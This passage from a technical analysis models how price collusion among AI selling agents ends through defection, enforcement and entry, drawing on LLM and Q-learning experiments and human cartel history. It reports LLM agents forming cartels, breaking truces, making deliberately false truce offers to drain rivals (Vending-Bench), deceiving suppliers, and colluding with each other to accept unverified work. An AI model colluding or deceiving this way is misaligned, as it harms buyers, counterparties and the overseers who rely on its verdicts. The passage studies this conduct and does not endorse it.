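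**Model size.** A larger and a smaller model colluded almost as successfully as two large ones, though they took longer to settle. In the run described in detail, the smaller model settled between $1.80 and $1.85, and the larger one then undercut it at $1.75, which the smaller model accepted. If the smaller model charged $1.80, the larger one earned about 5 per cent more than if both had charged $1.80. The smaller one earned about 8 per cent less, but still well above the competitive profit. A rule that ended a spell of collusion at the first undercut would have recorded a breakup here, even though the undercutting had become part of the arrangement.

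### More sellers

The published elevation figures for three, four and five sellers all use the competitive price for two sellers as the baseline. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so these figures understate how far the larger groups' prices were above the competitive level. Solving the demand formula for each group size gives the following.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Elevation above own competitive price | Patience needed to hold the monopoly price |
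|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% | 0.62 |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Four sellers priced about as far above their competitive level as two sellers did. With five sellers, the lowest price was still on average 15 per cent above the competitive level, although Keppo and colleagues report that collusion failed to emerge.

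The last column assumes perfect detection and a grim trigger. The temptation to defect grows with each extra seller, as the theory predicts, but agents with δ = 0.95 are far above the threshold in every case. Based on incentives alone, five sellers could have charged $2.10. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the sellers were uncertain about each other's strategies, and the agents' written reasoning became more defensive as the number of sellers grew.

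Part of the difficulty may also come from the stopping rule, which is harder for a larger group to satisfy. Suppose each seller other than the cheapest strays outside the 5 per cent band in one round out of 200, independently of the rest. A given stretch of 100 rounds then qualifies 61 per cent of the time with two sellers and 13 per cent with five. (What happens when the extra seller arrives after collusion has formed is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

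### The check with GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents settled at $2.31, a patient and a myopic agent at $2.00, and a pair with unequal data at $2.09. Prices were again lower when the sellers differed, which Keppo and colleagues take as support for their main result.

The profits support the opposite conclusion. The patient pair's average price of $2.31 was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned only about 7 per cent more than under competition, assuming both charged that average. On the same assumption, the pair with one patient and one myopic agent earned 50 per cent more, and the pair with unequal data 43 per cent more. These mixed pairs charged buyers less but had more profit to lose if collusion broke down, so they might last longer if profit is what holds an arrangement together.

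Telling patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion brought their price down to $1.04, barely above their cost of $1. They had this instruction from the first round, so the result is about whether collusion forms. Nobody has tested whether adding the instruction later would make an agent defect from a pair that is already colluding.

### What longer runs would add

Under the stopping rule, the runs of the ten patient pairs ended while the pairs were still colluding. Continuing them to round 1,000 would add about 8,050 rounds. If no pair broke up, the chance of a breakup would very probably be below 3/8,050, or 0.04 per cent, per round. If that chance stayed constant, the average arrangement would very probably last at least 2,700 rounds. Eight breakups would suggest an average nearer 1,000. A full run took 48 to 72 hours of computing, so the extension would need roughly 400 to 600 hours,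 a substantial amount but less than the study's total.

Longer runs would still not show what makes members defect. Every difference between sellers was in place from the first round, so researchers cannot tell a pair that never colluded from one that colluded and broke up. To measure the effect of patience on the hazard, a researcher could let patient pairs form, copy each one, set one agent's discount factor to 0 in one of the copies, and run both copies to the same fixed limit. The researcher could then use the log to estimate q from the number of price cuts that agents make on their own, and r from the share of those cuts after which high prices do not return. The same design would work for data access if the researcher hid the rival's prices from one seller partway through.

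### Defection when the end is known

The threat of lower future profits deters defection less when few rounds remain. In the worked example, defecting gains a member 5 in the current round and costs it 4 in each later round. A member that does not discount the future would keep colluding with two rounds left after the current one (a loss of 8) but defect with one left (a loss of 4).

Reasoning backwards from the last round implies that collusion should never start. Neither member has anything to lose in the last round, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they also defect in the round before, because there is no later collusion to protect. The same argument applies to every earlier round.

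*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) studies a market where this ought to happen. Sellers have a fixed stock that becomes worthless on a known date, like the seats on a flight. Running out of stock also weakens punishment, since a seller with nothing left cannot start a price war.

Even so, agents trained with either of two common deep reinforcement-learning methods learned to collude and sustained the collusion with rewards and punishments. Friedrich and colleagues explain that the backward argument holds only for perfect reasoners, while these agents learn imperfectly and face the same opponent over many selling seasons. Collusion persisted when the researchers changed the agents' settings, except when they deliberately made learning unstable.

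When agents know when their interaction will end, the risk of defection can depend on how many rounds remain as well as on how long the collusion has lasted. Suppose 20 pairs know that they will play exactly 60 rounds. Four end by defection after 28 rounds each, and 12 of the other 16 defect in the final round. Counting every round gives 16 endings in 1,072 rounds, or an average life of 67 rounds. Excluding the final round gives 4 endings in 1,056 rounds, or an average of 264, which is the better forecast for agents that will go on trading indefinitely. Survival models should therefore include the number of rounds remaining as a covariate, and experiments on duration should not tell agents the end date unless they are studying its effect.

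In a market with repeated seasons, the researcher also has to decide whether to count the end of each season as the end of the collusion. If prices fall in the last days before every flight and are high again when the next flight goes on sale, it makes more sense to treat the fall as a regular lapse within one arrangement.

### Broken agreements among LLM agents

In most experiments so far, researchers either forced the defection or inferred it from prices. Agents that can send messages sometimes make explicit agreements and then break them, which leaves a clearer record of defection.

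*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, describes auctions with three LLM buyers and three LLM sellers who could message each other. Agents from every major developer proposed minimum prices or took turns to win. Depending on the model, an LLM judge rated between 19 and 75 per cent of games at least 7 out of 10 for illegality. Sellers sent many messages urging each other not to undercut, so they evidently treated defection as a risk.

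The post does not record how the agreements ended. Each auction lasted only eight rounds, too few for three sellers taking turns to complete three full rotations. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4 seller complained that another's "aggressive pricing" was hurting everyone and proposed a minimum of 80. It also wrote that prices had risen from 66 to 83. If the messages are in order, prices recovered from the undercutting, though the undercutting may have come before any agreement.

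Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, lasts much longer. LLM agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that, in an early version of the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

Betrayals became prominent in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to accept a minimum price of $2.15 per drink and immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5 cut its price to match. If collusion ends when an agent breaks the agreement, this collusion ended almost immediately. If the end is instead defined by a fall in the average price, a one-cent cut would make little difference, and the end date would depend on how far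 prices fell afterwards.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Estimating the hazard of defection from these counts would also require the number of truces and how long each one lasted.

Some of the 11 may not have been collusive arrangements. Dagens reports that Opus 5's private reasoning showed it offering truces that it planned to break at once, to drain its rivals' cash. If Opus 5 never charged the agreed price, it had no joint conduct to defect from. Such cases belong in a separate count of false offers, because including them as spells of length zero would make genuine agreements look more fragile than they are.

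Opus 5 broke the most truces but finished second in the competitive round, with about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3 came third with about $3,200. Dagens reports that Opus 5 won, citing its record average balance of $11,182, but according to TechFeed that figure comes from the version in which each model plays alone.

Dagens reports that Opus 5's rivals responded to its betrayals partly by repeatedly asking the simulated management to fine or disqualify it, but management never intervened. If it had, enforcement would have been the immediate cause of some collusion ending, and defection the underlying cause. A platform that acts on such complaints should expect the two causes to become more or less common together.

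Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three newer models did not collude, although all of them deceived suppliers. Because they made no agreements that could be broken, the result is again about whether collusion forms, not what defection does to it. It also rests on four games with one combination of models. A group that colluded in half of all games would still go four games without colluding about 6 per cent of the time.

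## Measuring what new entrants do

When an entrant arrives, it may undercut the members until they stop colluding, or it may join them. The members may also drive it out with a price war, or ignore it because it is too small to matter. A study that logs only the first outcome cannot tell whether arrangements survive because few entrants arrive or because members cope well with those that do. The hazard of ending by entry has two parts:

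hazard = e × b,

where e is the chance that an entrant arrives in a given week and b is the chance that its arrival ends the arrangement.

Suppose a platform watches colluding pairs for 400 pair-weeks and sees 20 entrants. Six end the collusion, five join it, three leave after a price war, and six stay small. The entry rate, e, is then 0.05 per pair-week, the share of entrants that end collusion, b, is 0.30, and the hazard, which is their product, is 1.5 per cent a week. If the platform made entry easier and twice as many entrants came, but only 15 per cent of them ended the collusion, the hazard would not change. Twenty entrants give only a rough estimate of b, with a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 52 per cent.

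| Outcome | How to code it |
|---|---|
| The entrant undercuts and joint conduct ends | The spell ends by entry, in the last collusive round |
| The members absorb the entrant | The spell continues, and the entrant becomes a member at its first joint act |
| The members drive the entrant out | The spell continues if joint conduct resumes within the tolerance. Otherwise it ends by entry, and any later collusion is a new spell |
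| The members ignore the entrant | The spell continues, and the log tracks the entrant's market share |

The outcome of an entry can change over time. The vitamin B6 cartel's Chinese competitors were small in 1991, but by 1994 they had ended the cartel. The log should therefore update an entrant's outcome for as long as the entrant stays in the market. It should also label a price war against an entrant separately from punishment of a member, because the entrant never agreed to collude.

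### When members can absorb an entrant

In the worked example from the first section, two members share a collusive profit of 20. Each earns C = 10, a defector earns D = 15 once, and competition gives each N = 6. An equal third member cuts C to 6.7. If D and N stay the same, the patience needed to stay rises from 0.56 to

(15 − 6.7)/(15 − 6) = 0.93.

A member with δ = 0.7, who gained by staying with one partner, now earns 22.2 by staying and 29 by defecting.

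Keeping N at 6 probably overstates how hard absorption is, since each seller usually earns less when three compete than when two do. If competing sellers always split a total profit of 12, N falls to 4 and the threshold is 0.76. The member with δ = 0.7 still leaves, but one with δ = 0.8 stays.

| Members | Share of collusive profit (C) | Threshold if N stays at 6 | Threshold if competitors share 12 |
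|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 5 | None is high enough | 0.83 |
| 5 | 4 | None is high enough | 0.87 |

Absorption fails if any member's patience is below the threshold. It also fails, no matter how patient they are, if each member's share of the collusive profit is less than it would earn under competition.

With the same values of D = 15 and N = 6, a member with δ = 0.7 keeps colluding as long as C is at least 8.7, so an entrant can take up to 13 per cent of the collusive profit without causing that member to defect.

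### Q-learners that meet a stranger

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn tested whether Q-learners that collude with the rival they trained with can also collude with a new one. They used the same kind of two-seller market as Calvano et al. and trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels. They measured collusion by profit, scaled so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Pairs that had trained together averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on costs.

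Eschenbaum and colleagues then switched learning off and matched agents from different pairs, keeping costs and demand the same as in training. Average profits fell to about the competitive level over the first 1,000 rounds, and stayed there when the agents played on until their prices settled. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the index fell by 72 per cent on average, and most of the remaining gain went to the seller with the lower cost.

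Each agent had fitted its strategy to the partner it trained with. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but respond differently to a price cut. Eschenbaum and colleagues give an example of two pairs that learned the same high price in training. One pair returned to it from any starting point, while the other could settle at other prices. When an agent from one pair was matched with an agent from the other, they could settle at several different prices, but never at the high price.

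Collusion returned when the agents could keep learning. Across all combinations of costs, sellers again earned 65 to 88 per cent of the possible profit gain over competition. But the original training had taken more than 2 million rounds on average. If relearning took as long, agents that change prices every minute would need almost four years.

Newer algorithms may reach collusive prices much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that soft actor-critic, a more recent learning method, can do so within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price a minute. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the agents also punished price cuts enough to make them unprofitable. Frick did not introduce new rivals, so it is unknown whether these agents would return to collusion as quickly after one entered. It is also unclear how much the Q-learning results matter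 in practice, since *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that sellers use Q-learning widely.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that agents that could see only their own last price still reached high prices at higher cost levels, and kept them when paired with new partners. However, an agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond to a cut, so these prices are undefended in the sense used earlier. They would survive a new partner with the same habits, but might not survive an entrant that undercuts them.

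The experiment replaced one of two sellers rather than adding a third. The two sellers in the new pair had not interacted before, but each had already learned to collude, unlike many entrants. The result therefore shows that two colluders may fail to collude with each other. This is more relevant to whether incumbents can draw an entrant into collusion than to whether the entrant undercuts them.

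### One seller that goes its own way

In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) asked what happens when one seller in a colluding market replaces its AI agent with a person who sets its prices. They assumed that this person follows a no-regret strategy. Regret is how much more a seller would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, against the same rival prices. Under a no-regret strategy, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues, whatever the rivals do.

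In their model, N sellers offer identical goods at no cost, and the cheapest seller in each round gets every customer. Prices range from 0, the competitive level, to 1. The AI agents' strategies form an equilibrium, so no seller could earn noticeably more by changing its own. The limit on the price after one seller switches follows in three steps:

1. A seller with an equal share earned at most 1/N before the switch. It cannot earn noticeably more afterwards, or the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.
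2. Let c be what it earns after the switch. Because it has no regret, charging a fixed price p would not have earned much more than c. The rivals' lowest price can therefore be above p in at most a share c/p of rounds.
3. Averaged over all values of p, this keeps the market price at or below c(1 + ln(1/c)). With c = 1/N, the limit is (1 + ln N)/N.

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues construct agents for which the price does stay that high. One such seller can therefore break collusion in a large market but may make little difference in the two-seller markets used in most AI experiments. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that a rival can manipulate a seller into high prices even if that seller meets a stricter no-regret standard. Prices have to be competitive only when both sellers meet the stricter standard.

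A seller that replaces its agent with a person does not necessarily lose by it. In one of Collina and colleagues' examples, each of N agents charges 1 and threatens to charge 1/N forever if anyone undercuts. The person who replaces one agent triggers the threat, learns to charge just under 1/N and wins every sale. That seller earns about as much as before, while the others earn nothing.

The result has two exceptions. First, it requires that the seller earned no more than the median before switching (with unequal profits, the limit can be about twice as high). If the top earner switches, the price can stay close to 1, because the other agents may be deterring each other and not responding to the top earner at all. Second, the price can stay close to 1 if the agents adapt to the switch. They may keep charging 1 and let the person undercut them slightly and take nearly all the profit.

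Both exceptions matter for entrants. The argument depends on the seller's earlier earnings, and an entrant has none in this market. The members' strategies also may not be an equilibrium once another seller arrives. If the members ignore a single no-regret entrant, it could therefore take all their customers at a price just below 1 and leave buyers no better off. Two or more no-regret sellers guarantee a lower price whatever the others do, because they also undercut each other. The limit is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

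This theory concerns idealised agents, but Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with broadly similar results. In two of them, prices rose as more sellers used AI agents. In another, prices could be lower in markets with both human and AI sellers than in markets with only human sellers.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides field evidence on mixed markets. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no record of which stations adopted it, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing behaviour.

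Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner might buy it when local margins are already about to rise. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since headquarters is less likely to react to conditions in one town.

In the working-paper version, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent at stations with local competitors but did not raise them at stations without any. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted it but rose by 28 per cent when both did. One rival without the software was apparently enough to keep margins at their old level. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the same as for their mixed pairs of LLMs and Q-learners.

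Margins did not rise immediately. Econlife's *algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020) reports the researchers' hypothesis that the algorithms took about a year to learn to collude, which is an estimate of how long high margins took to form. The station without the software was there from the start, so the comparison shows what prevents high margins, not how quickly an entrant ends them. A study of entry would need towns where both stations already used the software and a third then opened, or where one of the two stopped using it.

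An outsider does not always keep prices down. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology.

### Cartels that gained members

Human cartels can absorb an entrant and carry on. Havell (2015), in *Membership, Stability and Internal Institutions in European Cartels*, describes how the citric acid cartel did this. At a meeting in March 1991, the four largest European producers fixed prices and divided up world output. They also set a share for Cerestar, a recent entrant that was not at the meeting and did not know the cartel existed. They told Cerestar about the arrangement in February 1992, and in May it formally accepted 5 per cent of the market.

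A 5 per cent share would be a poor offer to a seller that could supply everyone. In the worked example, such a seller would earn 1 by colluding and could earn 15 by undercutting. The offer roughly matched Cerestar's existing share of world output, which was close to 5 per cent. An AI agent selling software or other digital goods may have no limit on how much it can sell, so it could be harder to satisfy with a small share.

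Absorbing Cerestar did not end the cartel, which continued until 1995. By then another small member, Jungbunzlauer, had cheated repeatedly, and outside producers, mostly in China, were taking the cartel's customers. US authorities then raided Archer Daniels Midland over the lysine cartel and uncovered this one too. Enforcement was the immediate cause of the cartel's end, but cheating and entry had already weakened it.

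Havell also fitted Cox models to cartels that the European Commission penalised between 2001 and 2011. Cartels with more firms joining or leaving along the way had a lower risk of breaking down in each period. Small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join or leave.

Entry could prolong a cartel by turning a competitor into a member. In one group of models that Havell reviews, small firms join when the cartel needs them to survive and leave when it can manage without them. But he interprets his own result as showing that firms recognise which cartels are strong and feel free to come and go. Changing membership would then be a sign of stability rather than its cause. The "ever upgraded" error described earlier could also produce his result, unless the statistical model counts each change from the date it happened.

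### Adding a seller to a colluding LLM pair

Neither of the main LLM experiments described so far added a seller to an existing arrangement. Keppo and colleagues' larger groups all started together, and Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with another. Cahyono's results suggest that a colluder and a newcomer can influence each other. Gemini colluders accepted unverified work less often when paired with a newcomer that always refused than with their old partner. While the reward was still on, Gemini newcomers paired with a DeepSeek colluder accepted unverified work in 68 per cent of their verdicts, compared with 44 per cent for Gemini agents in pairs where both agents were new.

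A direct test could add a third seller with the same costs to Keppo and colleagues' patient pairs, which settled on a price of $1.80. The study's demand formula predicts what each response would be worth to the original two sellers.

| After entry | Each member's profit, compared with before |
|---|---|
| The entrant also charges $1.80 | 71% |
| Members stay at $1.80 and the entrant charges $1.54, its best price for one round | 46% |
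| All three charge the competitive price of $1.37 | 37% |

Absorption costs the members less here than in the worked example, because a third product attracts some buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing. With perfect detection and a grim trigger, the patience needed to hold the price at $1.80 rises only from 0.26 to 0.34, far below the agents' 0.95. If collusion still broke down, difficulty in coordinating with an unfamiliar entrant would be a likelier explanation than impatience.

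The middle row is awkward to code. The entrant would make nearly 60 per cent of all sales, yet the members would still earn more than they would under three-way competition. Under the profit rule they would still count as colluding, although buyers would have a much cheaper option.

The researcher should copy each pair's history at least three times. One copy continues without an entrant, one gains an LLM seller that is free to set its price, and one gains a simple program that always matches the lower of the pair's two prices. The program takes customers without undercutting anyone. If collusion survived the program but not the LLM seller, then the LLM seller's pricing, rather than the loss of customers to a third seller, would have ended it.

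## Where the independence assumptions fail and what to do about it

A platform that has logged how collusion among its agents ended may want to estimate how many members would have defected if nobody had enforced the rules. Doing this from the log alone, with margins of error, requires two assumptions that are not safe for AI agents. The first is that the causes of ending are independent risks, so that how soon enforcement would have reached a pair is unrelated to how soon a member would have defected. The second, needed for the margins of error, is that the spells of collusion are independent of each other, so that each one adds a full observation.

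The assumption that risks are independent matters only for questions about a world in which some cause is absent. According to *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data*, the cumulative incidence and the cause-specific hazard are the basic quantities that observed data can identify. In the 100-spell data set from the section on survival models, 25 per cent of arrangements ended by defection within three months, with enforcement and entry also present. That figure holds whether or not the causes are independent, but the 29 per cent estimated for a world without enforcement or entry relies on independence. Dependence between spells usually leaves both estimates about right on average, but makes them less precise than the standard formulas suggest.

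### How one cause changes another

Enforcement can cause defection even in pairs that it never reaches. Suppose that after every round an operator ends the collusion with probability h, without a fine, and both members then earn the competitive profit N for ever. Each round of collusion is worth C − N more than competition, but a member can count on the next round only with probability 1 − h. Compared with competing from now on, staying is worth an extra

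(C − N) × [1 + δ(1 − h) + δ²(1 − h)² + …] = (C − N) / [1 − δ(1 − h)].

Defecting is worth an extra D − N, once. A member therefore stays if

δ(1 − h) ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The right-hand side is the old threshold, 0.56 in the worked example, so the risk of enforcement has the same effect as lower patience. A member with δ = 0.60 stays if h is 0.05, because 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, which is above the threshold. If h rises to 0.10, the product falls to 0.54, below it, and the member defects before the operator has done anything to its pair.

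Among pairs that differ in patience, this doubling of h would lead members with δ between about 0.585 and 0.617 to defect. A log would probably show a burst of defections after the change and then a return to the usual rate. This assumes that the members know h, since an agent that has never read about or encountered enforcement has no reason to adjust.

Entry can also cause defection. Suppose members defect in 2 per cent of weeks before an entrant joins and in 6 per cent afterwards, because each member's share of the profit is smaller. If half of the observed weeks come after an entry, the average is 4 per cent. Using that average to predict the defection rate without entry would give twice the true rate.

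Defection can also lead to enforcement. In Harrington and Wei's model, a cartel that has just collapsed can be more or less likely to be discovered than an active one. Unlike members of an active cartel, its members have no future cartel profits to lose by applying for leniency. The fall in prices may also draw attention. Harrington and Wei describe a case in which a customer complains, the members hear of it and stop, and the formal investigation opens later. The collapse is then recorded as coming before discovery, even though the complaint caused it.

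Some arrangements may be more exposed to every cause of ending. In a cartel with many members, each gains more by cheating, and more people might reveal the cartel. Harrington and Wei calculated how long hypothetical cartels would last if the chances of collapse and of discovery each averaged 10 per cent per period and varied widely between cartels. The average cartel lasted 7.9 periods when the two chances were unrelated and 11.9 when their correlation was 0.7, because more cartels then had low chances of both and survived for a very long time.

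Such differences can make a trend misleading. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* examines why US cancer mortality was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen dramatically. The two diseases probably have linked causes, so progress against cardiovascular disease may partly explain the lack of progress against cancer.

The same could happen on a platform that shuts out entrants. Suppose 50 of its 100 colluding pairs are fragile, with a monthly risk of 20 per cent from defection and 40 per cent from entry, and the other 50 are robust, with risks of 2 and 4 per cent. In month 2, 7.4 per cent of the pairs that are still colluding defect. If the platform had blocked all entrants from the start, the figure would have been 10.1 per cent, because more fragile pairs would have survived month 1, even though each pair's risk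 of defection would have been the same.

### Why the log cannot reveal the dependence

Suppose a platform shuts down a colluding pair in week 5. The log would be the same whether one member would have defected in week 6 or neither would ever have defected. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that data with this kind of gap cannot show whether the risks are independent. In his setup, each subject has a potential survival time for each risk, which is how long it would last if that risk were the only one. The data contain only the shortest of these times and the risk it belongs to, and some set of independent risks can always reproduce them exactly.

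The analyst can easily construct that set by treating each cause-specific hazard observed in the data as the hazard that would apply if its cause acted alone. The resulting model fits perfectly even if the real risks are strongly linked. Tsiatis therefore warned that a good fit does not confirm the assumption of independence.

His example uses two risks, which can stand here for defection and enforcement, with time in months. The probability that defection alone would take longer than t₁ and enforcement alone longer than t₂ is

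exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

Without enforcement (t₂ = 0), the share of pairs that had not defected by month 5 would be exp(−0.5), or 0.61. With enforcement, the observed hazard of defection is 0.1 + 0.02t, which rises with age. An analyst who assumed independence would expect the same hazard without enforcement and would estimate the share at exp(−0.5 − 0.25), or 0.47. In this example, the hazard rises only because the pairs that enforcement is slow to reach tend to defect early, and those are the pairs still running.

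Measured features of the pairs, or covariates, can help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which they overturn this result, both for models in which a covariate multiplies the hazard, as in Cox's model, and for models in which it stretches or shrinks the lifetime. For instance, if some markets had almost no audits, they would show how soon members defect when enforcement is nearly absent. But the answer then depends on the assumed form of the model and on the rarely audited markets being otherwise like the rest.

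### How far the data go without independence

The data still limit how many pairs could have defected if nothing else had ended their spells. By month 3 in the 100-spell data set, 25 spells had ended in defection, and enforcement or entry had ended another 51 before any member defected. The number of defections by month 3 would therefore have been between 25, if none of those 51 pairs would have defected by then, and 76, if all of them would have. These are Peterson's bounds, which Bedford and Meilijson (1995) set out in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*. The lower bound is the cumulative incidence of the cause, and the upper bound is the share of spells that have ended from any cause.

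| Share ended by month 3 if this were the only cause | Lower bound | With independent risks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Defection | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Entry | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

The distance between the bounds equals the share of spells that other causes ended, so the bounds are useful when those causes are rare. If enforcement and entry had ended only 10 of the 100 spells, the range for defection would be 10 percentage points wide instead of 51. Sampling error widens the actual 51-point range to roughly 0.17 to 0.84.

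Bedford and Meilijson also describe a tighter condition, due to Crowder. Between any two dates, the share of pairs that would have defected must grow by at least the share observed to defect. For example, if it were at its upper bound of 0.30 in month 1, it would have to be at least 0.40 by month 3, because another 10 per cent of pairs defected in between.

The estimate that assumes independent risks is close to the lower bound for defection, and there is reason to think it is too low. Bedford and Meilijson remark that only a poor engineer would schedule maintenance without considering when a part is likely to fail. Similarly, a platform's auditors presumably look first at pairs that behave oddly, and some of those may be about to defect. If so, many of the pairs that enforcement stopped would soon have defected anyway.

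In one case that Bedford and Meilijson work through, assuming independence gives the longest possible average life for arrangements that only defection could end. Suppose arrangements end at a constant rate of 10 per cent a week, and 30 per cent of endings are defections, whatever the arrangement's age. If defection alone would also end arrangements at a constant rate, that rate must lie between 3 and 10 per cent a week. Independence implies 3 per cent, or an average life of 33 weeks, but the true average could be little more than 10 weeks.

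Peterson's bounds assume that removing enforcement would not change when members defect, although they are often described as free of assumptions. The condition on δ(1 − h) shows how this assumption can fail, and no bound computed from the log can rule that failure out. If 5 of the 25 observed defectors left only because they feared enforcement, they would have stayed without it, and the share defecting could be as low as 0.20.

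### Trying out different degrees of dependence

When the bounds are too wide to be useful, an analyst can assume a particular strength of dependence and work out what it implies. A copula is a formula that links two lifetimes while leaving the distribution of each one free. The strength of the link is commonly expressed as Kendall's τ. For two colluding pairs chosen at random, τ is the probability that the pair that would defect sooner would also end sooner from other causes, minus the probability that it would end later from them. It is 0 when the risks are independent and 1 when the order is always the same.

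With the Clayton copula, a common choice, the share that would not have defected is

[1 + Σ((Sₜ₋₁ − fₜ)⁻ᵃ − Sₜ₋₁⁻ᵃ)]^(−1/a), where a = 2τ/(1 − τ).

Here Sₜ₋₁ is the share of spells still running at the start of month t, and fₜ is the share of all spells that end by defection in that month. If τ is 0.5, then a is 2 and the three months of data give (1 + 0.38 + 0.48 + 0.91)^(−1/2) = 0.60, so 40 per cent would have defected.

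| Assumed τ | Share defecting by month 3 without other causes |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 |

The data give no reason to prefer one row over another. The copula is also an assumption, and a different copula with the same τ would give somewhat different numbers. The calculation is most useful for finding the value of τ at which a conclusion changes. For example, the claim that fewer than a third of pairs would have defected holds up to a τ of about 0.30. Someone who knows how the platform chooses pairs to audit may be able to judge whether the real dependence is stronger than that.

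### Modelling the path from one cause to another

When causes are linked through a logged event, such as a price war, a multi-state model can estimate the link directly. The model treats an arrangement as moving between states (colluding, in a price war, ended by enforcement, ended by break-up), with a separate hazard for each move. Collusion that lapses and re-forms is a move back to an earlier state, so the analyst no longer needs a fixed tolerance to decide when a lapse counts as an ending.

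In an invented example, a colluding pair has a 5 per cent chance each week of entering a price war and a 1 per cent chance of being caught. In each week of a price war, the pair has a 60 per cent chance of resuming collusion, a 10 per cent chance of breaking up for good and a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Otherwise the war continues. Across all possible paths, enforcement eventually ends 72 per cent of arrangements and break-ups end 28 per cent. About 38 per cent of the enforcement endings happen during a price war.

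The average arrangement in this example lasts 47 weeks, and enforcement ends about 1.5 per cent of arrangements a week. An analyst who assumed the risks were independent would predict an average of 65 weeks without price wars. The multi-state model predicts 100 weeks, because in that model price wars cause some of the enforcement.

*Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues* (Lindqvist, 2022) studies models of this family, with one final state for each cause. Different sets of states and moves between them can fit the same data equally well, so the analyst has to restrict the model before interpreting the estimates. This is mainly a problem when the intermediate states are hidden, such as "losing trust in the partner", rather than visible in a log, such as price wars.

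Each additional move also needs enough observed cases to estimate it. For example, when Cahyono replaced one GPT-6-Luna agent and kept the reward in place, pairs colluded at least once in 24 of 30 runs, but colluded again in only 15 of them. If a model had a state for "colluded once since the change", only those 24 runs would be available for estimating what happens next.

The simplest multi-state models also assume that only the current state matters. An agent that remembers an earlier price war may behave differently from an agent that has never been through one. The analyst can give second and later spells their own states, but this leaves even less data for each state.

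### When many spells amount to a few

Spells can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the causes of ending. Two pairs in unrelated markets may run the same base model, use the same vendor's software or draw on the same store of memory, so a single update can end dozens of arrangements in one night. Enforcement also spreads from case to case. Of 81 international cartels, 13 ended through an investigation begun elsewhere. A platform that catches one pair will probably look next at other pairs that use the same model.

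Experiments also create groups of related runs. Cahyono's runs that branch from the same saved history share everything before the branch and the sequence of tasks after it.

Statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect. If spells come in groups of m and the correlation between two spells in the same group is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and the effective sample is the number of spells divided by this. For 60 spells in groups of five with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the effective sample is about 27. Standard errors are 48 per cent larger than they would be for 60 independent spells.

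For the same number of spells, larger groups reduce the effective sample more. If the 60 spells came from two vendors with 30 each, the design effect would be 9.7 and the effective sample about 6. Adding spells to existing groups soon adds little to the effective sample. With 12 groups and ρ = 0.3, it cannot exceed 12/0.3, or 40, however many spells each group contains.

### How alike agents on the same model are

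Copies of one LLM behave alike even without contact and when they have a reason to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 LLMs open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When pairs were rewarded for giving the same answer, copies of one LLM matched 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time and people 3.5 per cent. Pairs of different LLMs showed the same pattern more weakly.

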